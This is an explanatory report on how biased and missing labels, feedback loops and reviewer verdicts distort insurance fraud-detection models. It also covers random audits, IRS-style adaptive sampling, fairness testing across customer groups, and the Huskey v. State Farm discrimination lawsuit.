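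Reviewers who defer to the software cause a different problem. For example, the team that cleared only a random 5% of flags would record 4,123 flags as fraud, although 68% of them were on honest customers. These labels would nearly copy the old model's flags. A model retrained on them would seem extremely accurate because it would be predicting what the old model had flagged.

### Withdrawn, settled and unresolved claims

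Even a correct verdict can become a wrong label, because a claims system records how a claim ended, which may not show whether it was fraudulent. In the Californian motor case, the policyholder withdrew the claim during the investigation. A database might list it as "closed without payment", just as it would list an honest claim withdrawn because the repair cost less than the policy's excess.

Settlements are just as ambiguous. *Loss risk through fraud in car insurance* (Ayuso, Bolancé and Guillén, 2011) reproduces figures from 21 Spanish insurers on 77,842 cases recorded as fraud. The claims came to about €304 million, and the insurers still paid €107 million, or 35%. They paid 14% of the amount claimed in fire cases and 45% in window cases. Some of that money may have covered the genuine part of inflated claims, and some may have gone to compromises, but the figures don't separate the two.

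*El frau a l'assegurança d'automòbil* (Ayuso and Guillén, 2003), a Catalan summary of the pair's research, reports that insurers and customers in Spain often negotiate informal settlements in cases that would tend to go to court in the United States. An insurer that labels every paid claim honest therefore mislabels some of the frauds it has already found. Labeling every reduced payment as fraud would instead include honest customers who accepted less than they were owed to end an argument.

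The way an insurer labels unresolved cases can more than double the number of frauds in its data. The Norwegian insurer Fremtind would have 1,582 frauds if it labelled the claims it closed for lack of evidence as honest, and 3,382 if it labelled them as fraud. Leaving these claims out doesn't solve the problem, because cases that are hard to prove probably differ from the others. A staged collision may be on camera, while an invented theft from a garden shed leaves little evidence, so a model trained without the unresolved cases learns mainly about fraud that is easy to prove.

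Deng notes that fraud outcomes often arrive late, through investigations, disputes or the police. If an insurer retrains its model in January and its software treats open cases as honest, any frauds referred in December and still open will be mislabelled. The cases that stay open longest may be the most elaborate frauds.

### Two groups with the same amount of fraud

Suppose an insurer has two groups of customers, A and B, who commit fraud equally often. It investigates a random 10% of claims from A and a random 5% from B, and always reaches the right verdict.

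| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Frauds (2%) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Investigations | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Recorded frauds | 100 | 50 |
| Recorded frauds per 1,000 claims | 2 | 1 |
| Recorded frauds per 100 investigations | 2 | 2 |

A model trained on all 100,000 claims would rate A as twice as risky. The last row shows that it isn't, but an insurer can calculate that row only if it kept a record of which honest-looking claims someone had investigated. The insurer would also have found 100 and 50 frauds if it had investigated 5,000 claims in each group and B really had half as much fraud. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes a similar point about diagnoses: observational data alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels.

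Suppose the insurer can again carry out 7,500 investigations the next year. If it splits them two to one between A and B, in proportion to the recorded frauds, it finds another 100 frauds in A and 50 in B. The ratio never changes, so each year's results seem to confirm the last. If it instead uses all 7,500 in A, it finds 150 frauds there and none in B. After two years, the running totals are 400 and 50, and A looks eight times as risky.

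The insurer finds 150 frauds a year under either policy, so its managers see no drop in performance. But the number of honest customers investigated in A rises from 4,900 to 7,350 a year. Sending every investigation to A can also cost the insurer money. If B's true fraud rate were 3%, the original investigations would have found 75 frauds there, still fewer than in A. Sending all 7,500 investigations to A would catch 150 frauds, compared with 225 if they all went to B.

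Giving the model more information can make this worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that a risk model should use all available data. In this example, group membership predicts the labels very well but doesn't predict fraud. A model given neither the group nor any other input that reveals it couldn't learn the false difference.

### When feedback runs away

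*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this process mathematically. In the model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. For an insurer, the officer would be an investigator, the areas customer groups, and the balls recorded frauds.

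When both areas have the same fraud rate, area A's long-run share of investigations is a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape here depends only on the starting counts. If the insurer starts with 100 recorded frauds in A and 50 in B, A's eventual share will average 67%, with a 95% chance of falling between about 59% and 74%. The correct share is 50%, but further investigations don't move A's share towards it. With starting counts of 2 and 1, the share could settle almost anywhere.

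When the rates differ, even at 10% and 11%, all the visits eventually go to the area with the higher rate, because it gains balls slightly faster, which brings more visits and more balls. But this can take a very long time. In a rough calculation with the same urn, starting from 100 recorded cases in each area, it takes nearly three million visits before the 11% area gets even two-thirds of them. For an insurer with a few thousand investigations a year, the bigger concern is biased starting counts, or a rule that sends every investigation to the top-scoring group at once.

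The model concentrates on one area sooner when the areas differ more or its memory is shorter. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past incidents, and gave each ball in their urn model a 1% chance of disappearing per round. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of police to the first area, but within 1,000 simulated days the model was sending 100% there. They also ran PredPol, a commercial policing program, on simulated crime for a year. Its allocations varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the correct rates.

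Crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop, because residents report them regardless of where the police are. For the two Oakland areas, the paper's formula puts the first area's share at about 60% when reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, close to the correct 56.7%. This assumes that people report crime at its true rate everywhere. Insurers have much less of this protection. They get some tip-offs from neighbours and other companies, but a successful fraud usually has no victim who knows about it.

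Several other assumptions also have to hold before the result applies to insurance.

| Assumption in the policing model | How well it fits insurers |
|---|---|
| Past recorded cases decide where people look | Well, if the model chooses the investigations; less well if handlers refer many claims on their own judgement |
| Each visit finds crime at the area's true rate | Well for random checks; badly when investigators take the most suspicious claims first |
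| The only information is a count for each area | Badly, since fraud models use many inputs, though the same loop could affect any combination of them |
| Crime rates never change | Doubtful, because investigations may deter fraud |

If investigators start with the most suspicious claims, their success rate in A will fall as they work down the list. That would slow the loop, provided the insurer still investigates enough claims in B to notice that it would do better there.

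Deterrence may not correct the error either. Dionne and colleagues treat auditing as a deterrent, so fraud might fall to 1% in A, which is heavily investigated, and rise to 3% in B, which is neglected. The 7,500 investigations in A would then find 75 frauds, while all 1,500 frauds in B would go undetected, so A would still look riskier.

Insurers may also have a different goal from the policing model's, which is to send police to each area in proportion to its share of crime. An insurer that wants to catch as much fraud as possible may be right to concentrate on the group where investigations succeed more often. But it can't learn from labels which group that is if it has stopped investigating the other one. Ensign and colleagues' proof and simulations show how a feedback loop can arise, but not how often insurers have one.

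### Misclassified motor claims in Spain

The most direct insurance evidence on wrong labels comes from Artís, Ayuso and Guillén (2002), in *Detection of Automobile Insurance Fraud With Discrete Choice Models and Misclassified Claims*. They used 1,995 motor claims from one Spanish insurer, for accidents between 1993 and 1996. About half were recorded frauds, a far higher share than in an ordinary year's claims. They fitted a logistic regression that allowed for frauds mislabelled as honest:

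Chance of a fraud label = (1 − γ) × chance of fraud

γ is the chance that the insurer recorded a fraudulent claim as honest. In an ordinary logistic regression, the predicted chance of a fraud label approaches 100% for claims with the strongest red flags. If the share of these claims labeled as fraud levels off at 95%, the modified model counts the missing 5% as undetected fraud. The estimate of γ was 4.7%, with a p-value of 0.043.

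Correcting for the error made the red flags look somewhat more informative. In Ayuso and Guillén's example, a 30-year-old driver with third-party cover admits fault and gives a suspicious account of the accident. The predicted chance of fraud was 63.2% with the correction and 61.1% without it. Half the claims in the sample were fraudulent, so the chance would be much lower for the same driver in an ordinary portfolio.

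The 4.7% is the share of frauds recorded as honest. This follows from the definition of γ, and *Fraud Detection Using a Multinomial Logit Model With Missing Information* (Caudill, Ayuso and Guillen, 2005) describes it the same way. But Ayuso and Guillén's Catalan summary applies it to the files that the insurer thought were honest. The two readings give nearly the same number of hidden frauds in their sample, 49 or 47, because half the files were fraudulent. They differ widely for the hypothetical insurer: 4.7% of its 2,000 frauds would be 94 claims, while 4.7% of its 98,000 honest claims would be about 4,600.

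The estimate is also less certain than its p-value suggests. Adding γ barely improved the fit, and a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the fit of the two models, gives a p-value of about 0.15, or 0.07 if it accounts for the fact that γ can't be negative. The calculation also depends on the assumed shape of the logistic curve, since some honest claims may look very suspicious.

The true share of missed fraud is probably well above 5%. The sample contained only claims that the insurer had confirmed as fraudulent or honest, so it left out the many that nobody examined closely. The method also finds hidden frauds by their resemblance to recorded ones, so it is likely to miss frauds without any of the usual red flags. Artís and colleagues assumed that every recorded fraud was real. That assumption would be badly wrong in the hypothetical insurer's data, where 21% of recorded frauds are honest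 customers' claims.

The Spanish results may also reflect the review process. Claims with a police report were much less likely to be labeled fraudulent, and claims with a suspicious account of the accident were more likely to be. Ayuso and Guillén reasonably suggest that police presence deters fraud. But handlers may also trust a claim with a police report and look at it less closely, and a suspicious account prompts them to investigate. We can't tell from the labels how much each explanation contributes.

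### Feeding back only cleared flags

An insurer that mainly wants fewer false positives might give its handlers a "not fraud" button and retrain the model only on the flags they clear. In the hypothetical example, 280 of the 2,926 cleared flags are fraudulent, or nearly 10%, compared with 2% of all claims. Retraining on them would make no customer more suspect, but it would teach the model to give lower fraud scores to claims that are almost five times as likely as average to be fraudulent.

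A model trained on reviewers' verdicts lowers its fraud scores most where reviewers are most lenient. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 flagged claims, of which 320 are fraudulent. Reviewers at the first office clear 20% of the frauds and 90% of the honest claims, or 676 in total. A hurried team at the second clears 60% of the frauds and 95% of the honest claims, or 838 in total. If the model's inputs distinguish the two offices' customers, it will lower its scores more for the second office's customers, although fraud is equally common at both. The 192 frauds that the second team cleared will count as honest claims in the training data.

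These mistakes are hard to undo because once the scores of similar claims fall below the threshold, reviewers stop seeing those claims and can't find fraud among them to correct the model. The number of flags also falls, so handlers have less to clear, which managers could easily take as proof that the feedback is working. The 600 frauds that the model never flagged can't appear among the cleared flags, so this feedback would not help the model find them.

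## Ways to learn from reviewers' corrections

When a reviewer confirms that a flag was wrong, the insurer can correct its data, change a rule, move the threshold, retrain the model or stop using the model. One false positive rarely shows which of these changes is needed. About 68% of the hypothetical insurer's flags are on honest customers even when the system works as designed, so the insurer has to look for patterns across many cleared flags.

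### Matching the correction to the error

| Pattern among cleared flags | Likely correction |
|---|---|
| A recorded fact was wrong | Correct it, find other customers with the same fault and rescore their claims |
| The facts were right, but one rule causes most of the errors | Rewrite or remove the rule |
| Errors concentrate just above the threshold | Raise the threshold |
| Errors cluster around a combination of accurate inputs, or fraud has changed | Retrain the model |
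| Flags are hardly better than picking claims at random, or one group suffers far more errors and retraining doesn't help | Withdraw the model |

It makes sense to check the data before retraining the model. The customer in the sample record had held a policy since 2023, but the database listed the policy as new. If the software resets the start date whenever someone changes policy, many long-standing customers will look new. Retraining on their cleared flags would teach the model to underestimate the risk of policies that really are new. The insurer should also undo any effects of the error, such as the claim's garage being linked to fraud.

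Rules are the quickest to change. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a payment system in which investigators write the rules themselves, adding some when new kinds of fraud appear and removing those that cause too many false alerts. They can't edit the statistical model, which changes only through retraining. An insurer could likewise fix the postcode rule in an afternoon by matching full addresses.

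Moving the threshold helps only if the model ranks claims reasonably well. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,340 flags score between 0.80 and 0.85, and only 80 (8%) are fraudulent. That rate is below the 14% that would justify a full review of an $8,000 claim. Raising the threshold to 0.85 avoids flagging 920 honest customers, misses 80 more frauds and lifts precision from 32% to 40%. But reviewers then stop seeing claims in that range, as with retraining on cleared flags.

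### Quick verdicts and late labels

An insurer retraining its fraud model must decide how much weight to give reviewers' verdicts, which are recent but cover only suspicious cases. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied this problem in card payments, where investigators check a few alerts a day and return their verdicts quickly. Labels for the other transactions arrive later, when cardholders dispute a purchase or enough time passes without a dispute.

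If one model learns from all these labels together, the late ones swamp the verdicts. The researchers instead trained one model on the verdicts and another on the late labels, then averaged the two fraud probabilities. They tested this on two sets of European online card payments, the larger with about 54.8 million transactions, of which 0.24% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that late labels took a week. These are the results for the larger set:

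| Training data | Fraudulent cards among the 100 checked | Ranking of all transactions (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and late labels in separate models, averaged | 37 | 0.94 |
| Verdicts only | 32 | 0.87 |
| Verdicts and late labels in one model | 25 | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 25 | 0.94 |
| Every recent transaction, correctly labelled at once (unrealistic) | 30 | 0.96 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine transaction. The model trained only on verdicts was good at sorting the most suspicious cards but the worst at ranking payments overall. An insurer that retrains only on reviewed flags could have the same problem if it uses the model to screen every claim.

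The method depends on cardholders noticing and disputing fraud. Missed insurance fraud rarely has a victim who complains, so an insurer's late labels would record most missed frauds as honest claims. Keeping the two kinds of label separate is still sensible for insurers, but they may not see the same gain from 25 to 37.

### Spreading a verdict to similar cases

Reviewers can label only a tiny share of cases, so some methods pass each verdict on to connected ones. Kadam (2024), in *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation*, links transactions that share details such as a phone number or an email address. A transaction that an expert marks as fraudulent gets a score of 100, and each neighbour's score rises by

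score of the marked case × (strength of the link ÷ strongest possible link) × similarity

Suppose two insurance claims share a phone number, with a link at 80% of maximum strength and a similarity of 0.8. If an investigator marks the first as fraud, the second claim's score rises by 64 points. A third claim that shares only a garage with the second, with a link strength of 20% and the same similarity, gains about 10. The calculation continues outwards until the changes become negligible. The fraud model then uses the scores as an extra input.

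Kadam works at Vesta, a payment-fraud prevention company, and tested the method on 1.25 million of its e-commerce transactions, 3,457 of which experts had annotated. Across 17 kinds of model, the average AUC rose from about 0.63 without feedback to 0.67 with it, and to 0.69 when the feedback also spread to neighbouring cases. On a public set of Yelp reviews, feedback improved AUC by 5.3% on average, and spreading it added another 2.1%. Models that use the links between cases gained the most.

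There are reasons to doubt these figures. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, but logistic regression scored 0.33 on the payment data, which means it usually ranked genuine transactions above fraudulent ones. Reversing its scores would have given 0.67. Such a low score suggests a mistake in the data or the set-up. During testing, experts also annotated 150 transactions from each class in every batch, but an insurer couldn't pick out 150 frauds before anyone had checked the claims.

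The method has a more basic limitation with false positives, because only fraud verdicts spread, and they can only raise scores. If an investigator wrongly upholds a flag on a garage's customer, the scores of everyone connected to that customer rise, whereas clearing the customer would not have lowered them. An insurer using this method would need to let cleared flags lower scores too, and to remove the added points when a verdict changes on appeal.

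### Second opinions and graded labels

A wrong verdict can affect many later scores, so it may be worth having a second reviewer judge each flag. Suppose again that reviewers recognise 80% of frauds and clear 90% of honest claims. Suppose also that two of them judge each of the 4,340 flags without seeing each other's answer, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Verdicts | Frauds | Honest claims | Share fraudulent |
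|---|---|---|---|
| Both say fraud | 896 | 29 | 97% |
| They disagree | 448 | 529 | 46% |
| Both clear it | 56 | 2,381 | 2% |

With one reviewer, 21% of the claims recorded as fraud were honest. If the insurer records fraud only when two reviewers agree, this falls to 3%, but 224 frauds that a single reviewer would have recognised go unrecorded. Sending the second reviewer only the 1,414 flags that the first upheld gives the same 925 confirmed cases as reviewing every flag twice, and takes 2,926 fewer reviews.

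It is optimistic to assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. If both reviewers distrust people without receipts, they'll make the same mistakes, and their agreement will look like strong evidence even when they're wrong.

Graded labels let the insurer keep the uncertain cases. Instead of calling each claim fraud (1) or honest (0), it can use the shares in the table, so a claim on which reviewers disagree gets 0.46. A common training method then minimises

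−[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

where y is the label and p is the model's predicted chance of fraud. With y at 0.46, this is lowest when p is also 0.46, so the model learns that the claim is doubtful. Fremtind's 1,800 claims closed for lack of evidence would suit a label somewhere in the middle. To choose the number, an insurer could thoroughly reinvestigate a random sample of such claims, though some would remain unprovable.

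Kadam's experts also used a scale from 0 to 100, but the experiment didn't compare it with yes-or-no answers. One investigator's 70 may be another's 40, so the insurer would have to check each investigator's scores against cases with known outcomes.

### Choosing cases that teach the model most

Active learning chooses the next cases to label by how much they are likely to improve the model. The usual approach, uncertainty sampling, picks cases with a predicted chance of fraud near 50%. Marfaing and Garcia found more positives by checking the cases with the highest scores. They also tried using active learning for only the first 100 checks, but any later gains never made up for the positives missed early on. However, they started from a random 1% of each dataset, while an insurer usually starts from claims that its old model flagged.

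Active learning can do worse than random sampling when it starts from biased labels. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested this with news articles and hate speech, where about 1% of the texts belonged to the class they wanted to find. They left known subgroups out of the starting labels and compared eight strategies with random sampling. On the news articles, almost every strategy found the missing subgroup. On the hate speech data, the strategies based on uncertainty recovered less of the missing subgroups than random sampling did.

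An insurer's model could fail in the same way if it learned mainly from new-policy fraud. It might confidently give inflated repair bills a 2% chance of fraud, and uncertainty sampling would then never select them. Discriminative active learning, which looks for cases unlike those already labelled, recovered 55% of the missing hate speech subgroups. Overall accuracy did not show these differences, so an insurer would have to test its model on each known type of fraud separately.

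Another problem is that the people who label cases make mistakes. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) considers both which cases to label and who should label them. One of its motivating examples is warranty claims in manufacturing, where technicians have time to categorise only some claims.

Reviewers may also refuse to check cases that are probably genuine. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that fraud investigators would ignore requests to check such payments, because each one takes time from a more suspicious case. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) similarly concludes that choosing every check at random is impractical in a working system. With fraud in 0.2% of transactions, investigators would need about 500 random checks to find one case. That is a good argument against choosing every case at random, but it doesn't rule out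 choosing a small share that way.

### Random audits

In a random audit, the insurer fully reviews claims chosen at random with a known probability, regardless of their score. This gives the insurer labels for claims that neither the model nor a handler suspected.

Revelas and colleagues used simulations to compare ways of choosing which insurance claims to investigate. A strategy insurers often use could be inconsistent, meaning that its estimates might never settle on the true fraud probabilities, however many claims the insurer investigated. A version that selected some claims at random was consistent. Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks options at random in line with current beliefs about which is best, could be slow to learn low fraud probabilities. The researchers' conditions for consistency are conjectures.

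To estimate the total amount of fraud, the insurer gives each audited fraud a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ chance of selection

In the earlier example of two groups with equal fraud, the insurer investigated A twice as often as B and recorded twice as many frauds there. Weighting removes the difference:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of selection | 10% | 5% |
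| Frauds found | 100 | 50 |
| Weight | 10 | 20 |
| Estimated frauds | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Estimated fraud rate | 2% | 2% |

This works only if every claim had some chance of selection and the insurer recorded that chance at the time. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried a similar correction on investigators' verdicts about card alerts, and the model trained on those verdicts got worse, finding 26 fraudulent cards per 100 with weights and 32 without. The riskiest payments were the most likely to reach an investigator, so they got the smallest weights and the model learned less from the clearest frauds. The correction worked when the researchers instead drew cases at random from payments above €500.

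The same method can estimate how much fraud the hypothetical insurer's model misses. If the insurer audits 1,000 of its 95,660 unflagged claims and finds six frauds, each represents about 96 claims, so the insurer would estimate that the model missed about 574 frauds. The true number is 600, and the estimate's 95% confidence interval would run from about 210 to 1,250. If the auditors recognise only half of frauds, the estimate will be about half what it should be.

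### What 300 clean audits can show

Sometimes the insurer only needs to know that fraud is below a limit. In the earlier example, about 300 clean audits supported a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The reason is that if 1% of claims were fraudulent, the chance of finding none in 300 random audits would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Higher fraud rates would make a clean result even less likely. A shortcut is to divide three by the number of audits, which here gives 1%. If the auditors find one fraud, they need about 473 audits in total to support the same conclusion.

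The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every fraud. If they recognise half, a true rate of 1% would still produce a clean result about 22% of the time, and the insurer would need nearly 600 clean audits.

A clean result is also hard to get when the true rate is only slightly below the limit. Of the hypothetical insurer's unflagged claims, 0.63% are fraudulent, so 300 audits would find no fraud only about 15% of the time. The insurer might need around 3,700 audits to show that a rate of 0.63% is below 1%.

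### Holdouts in life insurance

Life insurers have a related practice for applications. In accelerated underwriting, some applicants can skip the medical examination and the blood and urine tests, and the insurer relies on their answers and on data such as prescription histories. To check whether this works, an insurer can run a random holdout. It tests some of the qualifying applicants anyway, chosen at random, and compares the results with the decision it would otherwise have made.

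Suppose 1,000 people who say they don't smoke take the tests, and 20 have traces of nicotine they can't explain. The insurer can estimate that about 2% of similar applicants have misstated their smoking. It can then decide whether skipping the tests would save more than those misstatements would cost.

Withdrawals make the estimate less certain. If another 80 people drop out when they hear about the blood test, they might be smokers or might just dislike needles. Between 20 and 100 of the 1,080 people selected could then be smokers, or 1.9% to 9.3%. The insurer should therefore count the people who withdraw rather than quietly replace them. People in a holdout also know a test is coming, so some will answer more honestly. Auditing medical records after the policy starts avoids this problem, but may reveal a misstatement only once the customer depends on the cover.

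### Combining detection and measurement in tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long run random audits alongside targeted ones. Its research programme randomly selects roughly 15,000 tax returns a year, with different chances for different kinds of taxpayer, and auditors check them almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate total underpayment and to train a risk score that helps choose other taxpayers for targeted audits. It doesn't train the score on targeted audits, so a group doesn't look riskier just because the IRS audits it heavily.

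In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could both maximize reward and produce population estimates. They treated random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small population and let each method choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. The methods received results a year late, as often happens in practice.

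Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, sorts returns into bins by predicted underpayment. It picks a bin at random, favoring those with higher predicted underpayment, and then picks a return at random from that bin. Because each return's chance of selection is known, the IRS could weight the results as in the two-group example.

| How the method chose returns | Tax recovered | Average bias in the estimate | Spread of estimates | Audits with no change |
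|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest, some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

Bias measures how far the estimates of average underpayment per taxpayer were from the truth on average, and spread (the standard deviation) measures how much they varied between repeated tests. Henderson and colleagues prefer their method because public agencies often need estimates with no systematic bias. The method recovered more than three times as much as random selection, but any single estimate could be badly wrong.

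An insurer could reasonably choose the method that mixed in some random audits instead. Its typical error, combining bias and spread, was about 10%, compared with 15% for fully random selection, 19% for auditing the highest predictions and 31% for Adaptive Bin Sampling. It also recovered only about 5% less money than auditing the highest predictions. The mixed method doesn't guarantee that the bias will stay small, so the insurer should keep comparing its estimates with those from the random audits alone.

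The experiment started with two years of entirely random audits, which few insurers have. Tax auditors can also correct a return by any amount, while a fraud investigation often ends without a clear answer.

### When audits are too old

An audit describes claims from the past, but an insurer wants to know whether it can safely automate decisions today. Deng developed a method called freshness-constrained audit capacity to deal with this. It allows automation for a range of scores only if

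upper estimate of the past error rate + (allowed change per period × average age of the audits) ≤ error limit

On one day in a set of online payment data, the system had audit results for 6,643 low-scoring payments, of which 85 (1.28%) were fraudulent. Deng's upper estimate of the fraud rate was higher, at 1.906%, because the method tests many thresholds and dates and has to allow for results that look good by chance. That was still below the 2% limit, so the system could approve low-scoring payments automatically. It approved 2,777 that day and sent 490 to people, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. In the end, 1.48% of the automatic approvals were fraudulent.

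This approval assumed that nothing had changed since the audits, which were 15 days old on average. The audited figure was only 0.094 percentage points below the limit, so allowing for a rise of even 0.007 points a day would have stopped the automation.

Without some assumption about change, no rule based only on claims, scores and completed audits can guarantee a low error rate today. Deng proves this by imagining two worlds in which all three are the same. In one, every claim the system is about to approve is honest, and in the other, every one is fraudulent. The system has the same information in both, so it approves the claims even when they are all fraudulent.

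The high automation rates reported earlier, between 67% and 84%, also assumed that the error rate would not change, and they fell quickly once Deng allowed it to rise. If it could rise by 2.5% of the limit in each period, the system automated only 5.4% of online purchases, 5.4% of card transactions and 59.5% of cryptocurrency transactions. If it could rise by 10% of the limit in each period, the system automated nothing.

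Auditing more cases reduces reviewers' work only up to a point. The system needs enough evidence from audits to automate, but beyond that point extra audits use up the time that automation saves. For the online purchases, people had to review 27.0% of cases at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10% and 37.6% at 30%.

Two weaknesses matter particularly for insurers. Deng simulated the audits by revealing labels already in the datasets, so no analyst spent time on them or made a mistake. Claims investigations can also take weeks, and on the card data, lengthening the simulated delay from zero to seven hours cut the share of periods with enough evidence to automate from 25.4% to 2.9%.

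The allowance for change is also a guess that nobody can test in advance. Deng tried to estimate it from past audits, but there were too few to give a useful figure. In one set of simulations where the true error rate was slightly above the limit, the system wrongly approved automation in up to 61% of trials when the allowance was half the real change, compared with 4% when the allowance was correct. An insurer should probably choose a cautious figure and stop automating as soon as it learns of a new kind of fraud, without waiting for the next round of audits.

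### Testing a retrained model before release

Randomly audited claims are also the best test data for a retrained model, because the old model didn't select them. The insurer should set some aside before training, preferably recent ones, and have auditors decide them without seeing either model's score. It should then run both models on these claims, each at the threshold it would have in practice.

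Suppose group A makes 80% of claims and group B makes 20%. The insurer audits 2,000 claims from each group and finds 40 frauds and 1,960 honest claims in each.

| | Old model, A | New model, A | Old model, B | New model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claims flagged | 59 (3%) | 39 (2%) | 59 (3%) | 98 (5%) |
| Frauds caught | 28 (70%) | 30 (75%) | 28 (70%) | 30 (75%) |

When the groups are weighted by their real sizes, the overall false positive rate falls from 3% to 2.6%, and the new model seems to catch more fraud. An insurer that looked only at the totals would release it, even though it would flag honest customers in group B much more often than before.

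The test measures false positives much better than missed fraud because it contains far more honest claims. The rise from 3% to 5% in B is unlikely to be chance, but catching 28 of 40 frauds is compatible with a true detection rate from about 55% to 82%, so the apparent improvement to 75% could easily be chance. If B made up only 5% of a simple random sample of 300 claims, the test would include about 15 claims from B, so the insurer should audit more claims from small groups and weight them afterwards.

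The insurer should write down its limits before seeing the results. For instance, it might refuse to release a model that raises any group's false positive rate by more than half a percentage point. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for the new model may decide that whatever increase it produced is acceptable. If the model fails and the team adjusts it, they should test it again on newly audited claims, because if they keep retesting on the same claims, a model will eventually pass by luck.

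### When the insurer doesn't know who is in which group

Insurers can usually compare errors by age or area directly, but for race or ethnicity they often have to rely on estimates. A common method starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to a group, then adjusts it for where the customer lives:

odds of belonging to B = odds from the surname × how much likelier B's members are than A's to live in that area

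If 40% of people with the surname belong to B, the odds that this customer does are 2 to 3. If B's members are three times as likely as A's to live in the area, the odds become 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. The insurer can count this customer as two-thirds of a person in B and one-third in A when it calculates error rates. This is usually better than putting everyone above 50% entirely in B, but it doesn't remove the errors.

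Wrong group assignments can hide unfairness. Suppose the false positive rate is 2% in group A and 5% in group B, the groups are equally large, and the method puts a random 20% of each group in the other. The measured rates will be 2.6% and 4.4%, so the gap will appear to be 1.8 points instead of 3.

They can also exaggerate it. Imagine two equally large areas where 60% and 20% of customers belong to B. A fraud model flags 5% of honest customers in the first area and 2% in the second, regardless of group. The true rates are 4.25% for B and 3% for A. An insurer that treated everyone in the first area as B and everyone in the second as A would measure 5% and 2%, more than doubling the gap. This is a particular danger when the fraud model and the method for estimating groups use the same addresses.

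A voluntary survey of randomly chosen customers can help check the estimates, though people who expect discrimination may be less willing to answer. The insurer should keep the answers and the estimates away from claims handlers and use them only to compare groups, because a 67% chance is very weak evidence about one person.

### The burden on honest customers

The main objection to random audits is that most of them burden honest people. If 2% of customers commit fraud, about 980 of every 1,000 customers audited at random are honest. In Henderson and colleagues' experiment, choosing all 600 returns at random led to about 319 audits a year that changed little or nothing, compared with 226 under Adaptive Bin Sampling. They note that such audits can seem unfair and may make people less willing to comply later.

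Full investigations would also cost far more than they recover. At the earlier figures of $400 for each review and $200 for the burden on an honest customer, 1,000 random audits cost nearly $600,000. If each claim is for $8,000 and auditors prove half of the 20 frauds, the insurer saves only $80,000. The workload may be an even bigger obstacle. An insurer that investigates one claim in a thousand, as Fremtind does, would investigate 100 of every 100,000 claims, so adding 300 full random audits would quadruple its investigators' work.

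A lighter audit can avoid most of this. The insurer can pay the claim on time, then check the file, confirm the invoice with the garage and look for the same photographs in other claims. It contacts the customer only if something doesn't fit. These checks will miss some fraud, so the insurer should fully investigate a small random share of the audited claims to find out how much. It can also exempt anyone it has audited in the past few years from further audits.

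Some random auditing is justified on these terms, because honest customers also suffer when an insurer can't find its own mistakes. The hypothetical insurer already flags 2,940 honest customers. If 1,000 quiet file checks let it remove even a few hundred of those flags, honest customers as a whole would probably be better off. An insurer that doesn't plan to change its rules, thresholds or model in response to the results has no good reason to run the audits.

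## Outcomes in deployed systems

Insurers publish little about their flags, so most public knowledge of deployed systems comes from lawsuits, complaints and government programmes. The main American lawsuit still rests on allegations, while three government systems have produced measured results.

### Huskey v. State Farm

Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners in Illinois, are suing State Farm, the largest home insurer in the United States. They argue that its software sends Black customers' claims for extra scrutiny more often than white customers', which delays payment. Because they allege disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral policy harms one group more than another, they don't have to show that anyone intended this.

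Hail damaged Huskey's roof in June 2021. According to *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (Huskey and Wynn, 2023), she heard nothing for more than a month, and then an adjuster visited but declined to inspect the outside of the roof. Nearly four months after she filed her claim, State Farm agreed to pay for interior repairs only. Wynn's case is more useful because her claim can be compared with that of a white neighbour who also had a State Farm policy. A storm tore the roof membrane off Wynn's townhome and the three attached to it, and she and the neighbour filed claims on the same day. Wynn's claim reportedly took about three months longer, with extra inspections, extra documents and dozens more conversations. The storm and the type of building were the same, but one pair of neighbours can't show a pattern.

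For that, the plaintiffs rely on a 2021 survey by the polling company YouGov of 799 State Farm customers in six Midwestern states.

| | White customers (648) | Black customers (151) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid within a month | 39% | 30% |
| Had to send extra documents | 46% | 64% |
| Three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% |

The complaint puts the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at below 1% for documents, below 5% for payment times and below 10% for interactions. The categories in the last row overlap, because the complaint describes the other customers as having "one-to-three" interactions, and a customer with exactly three would fit both descriptions.

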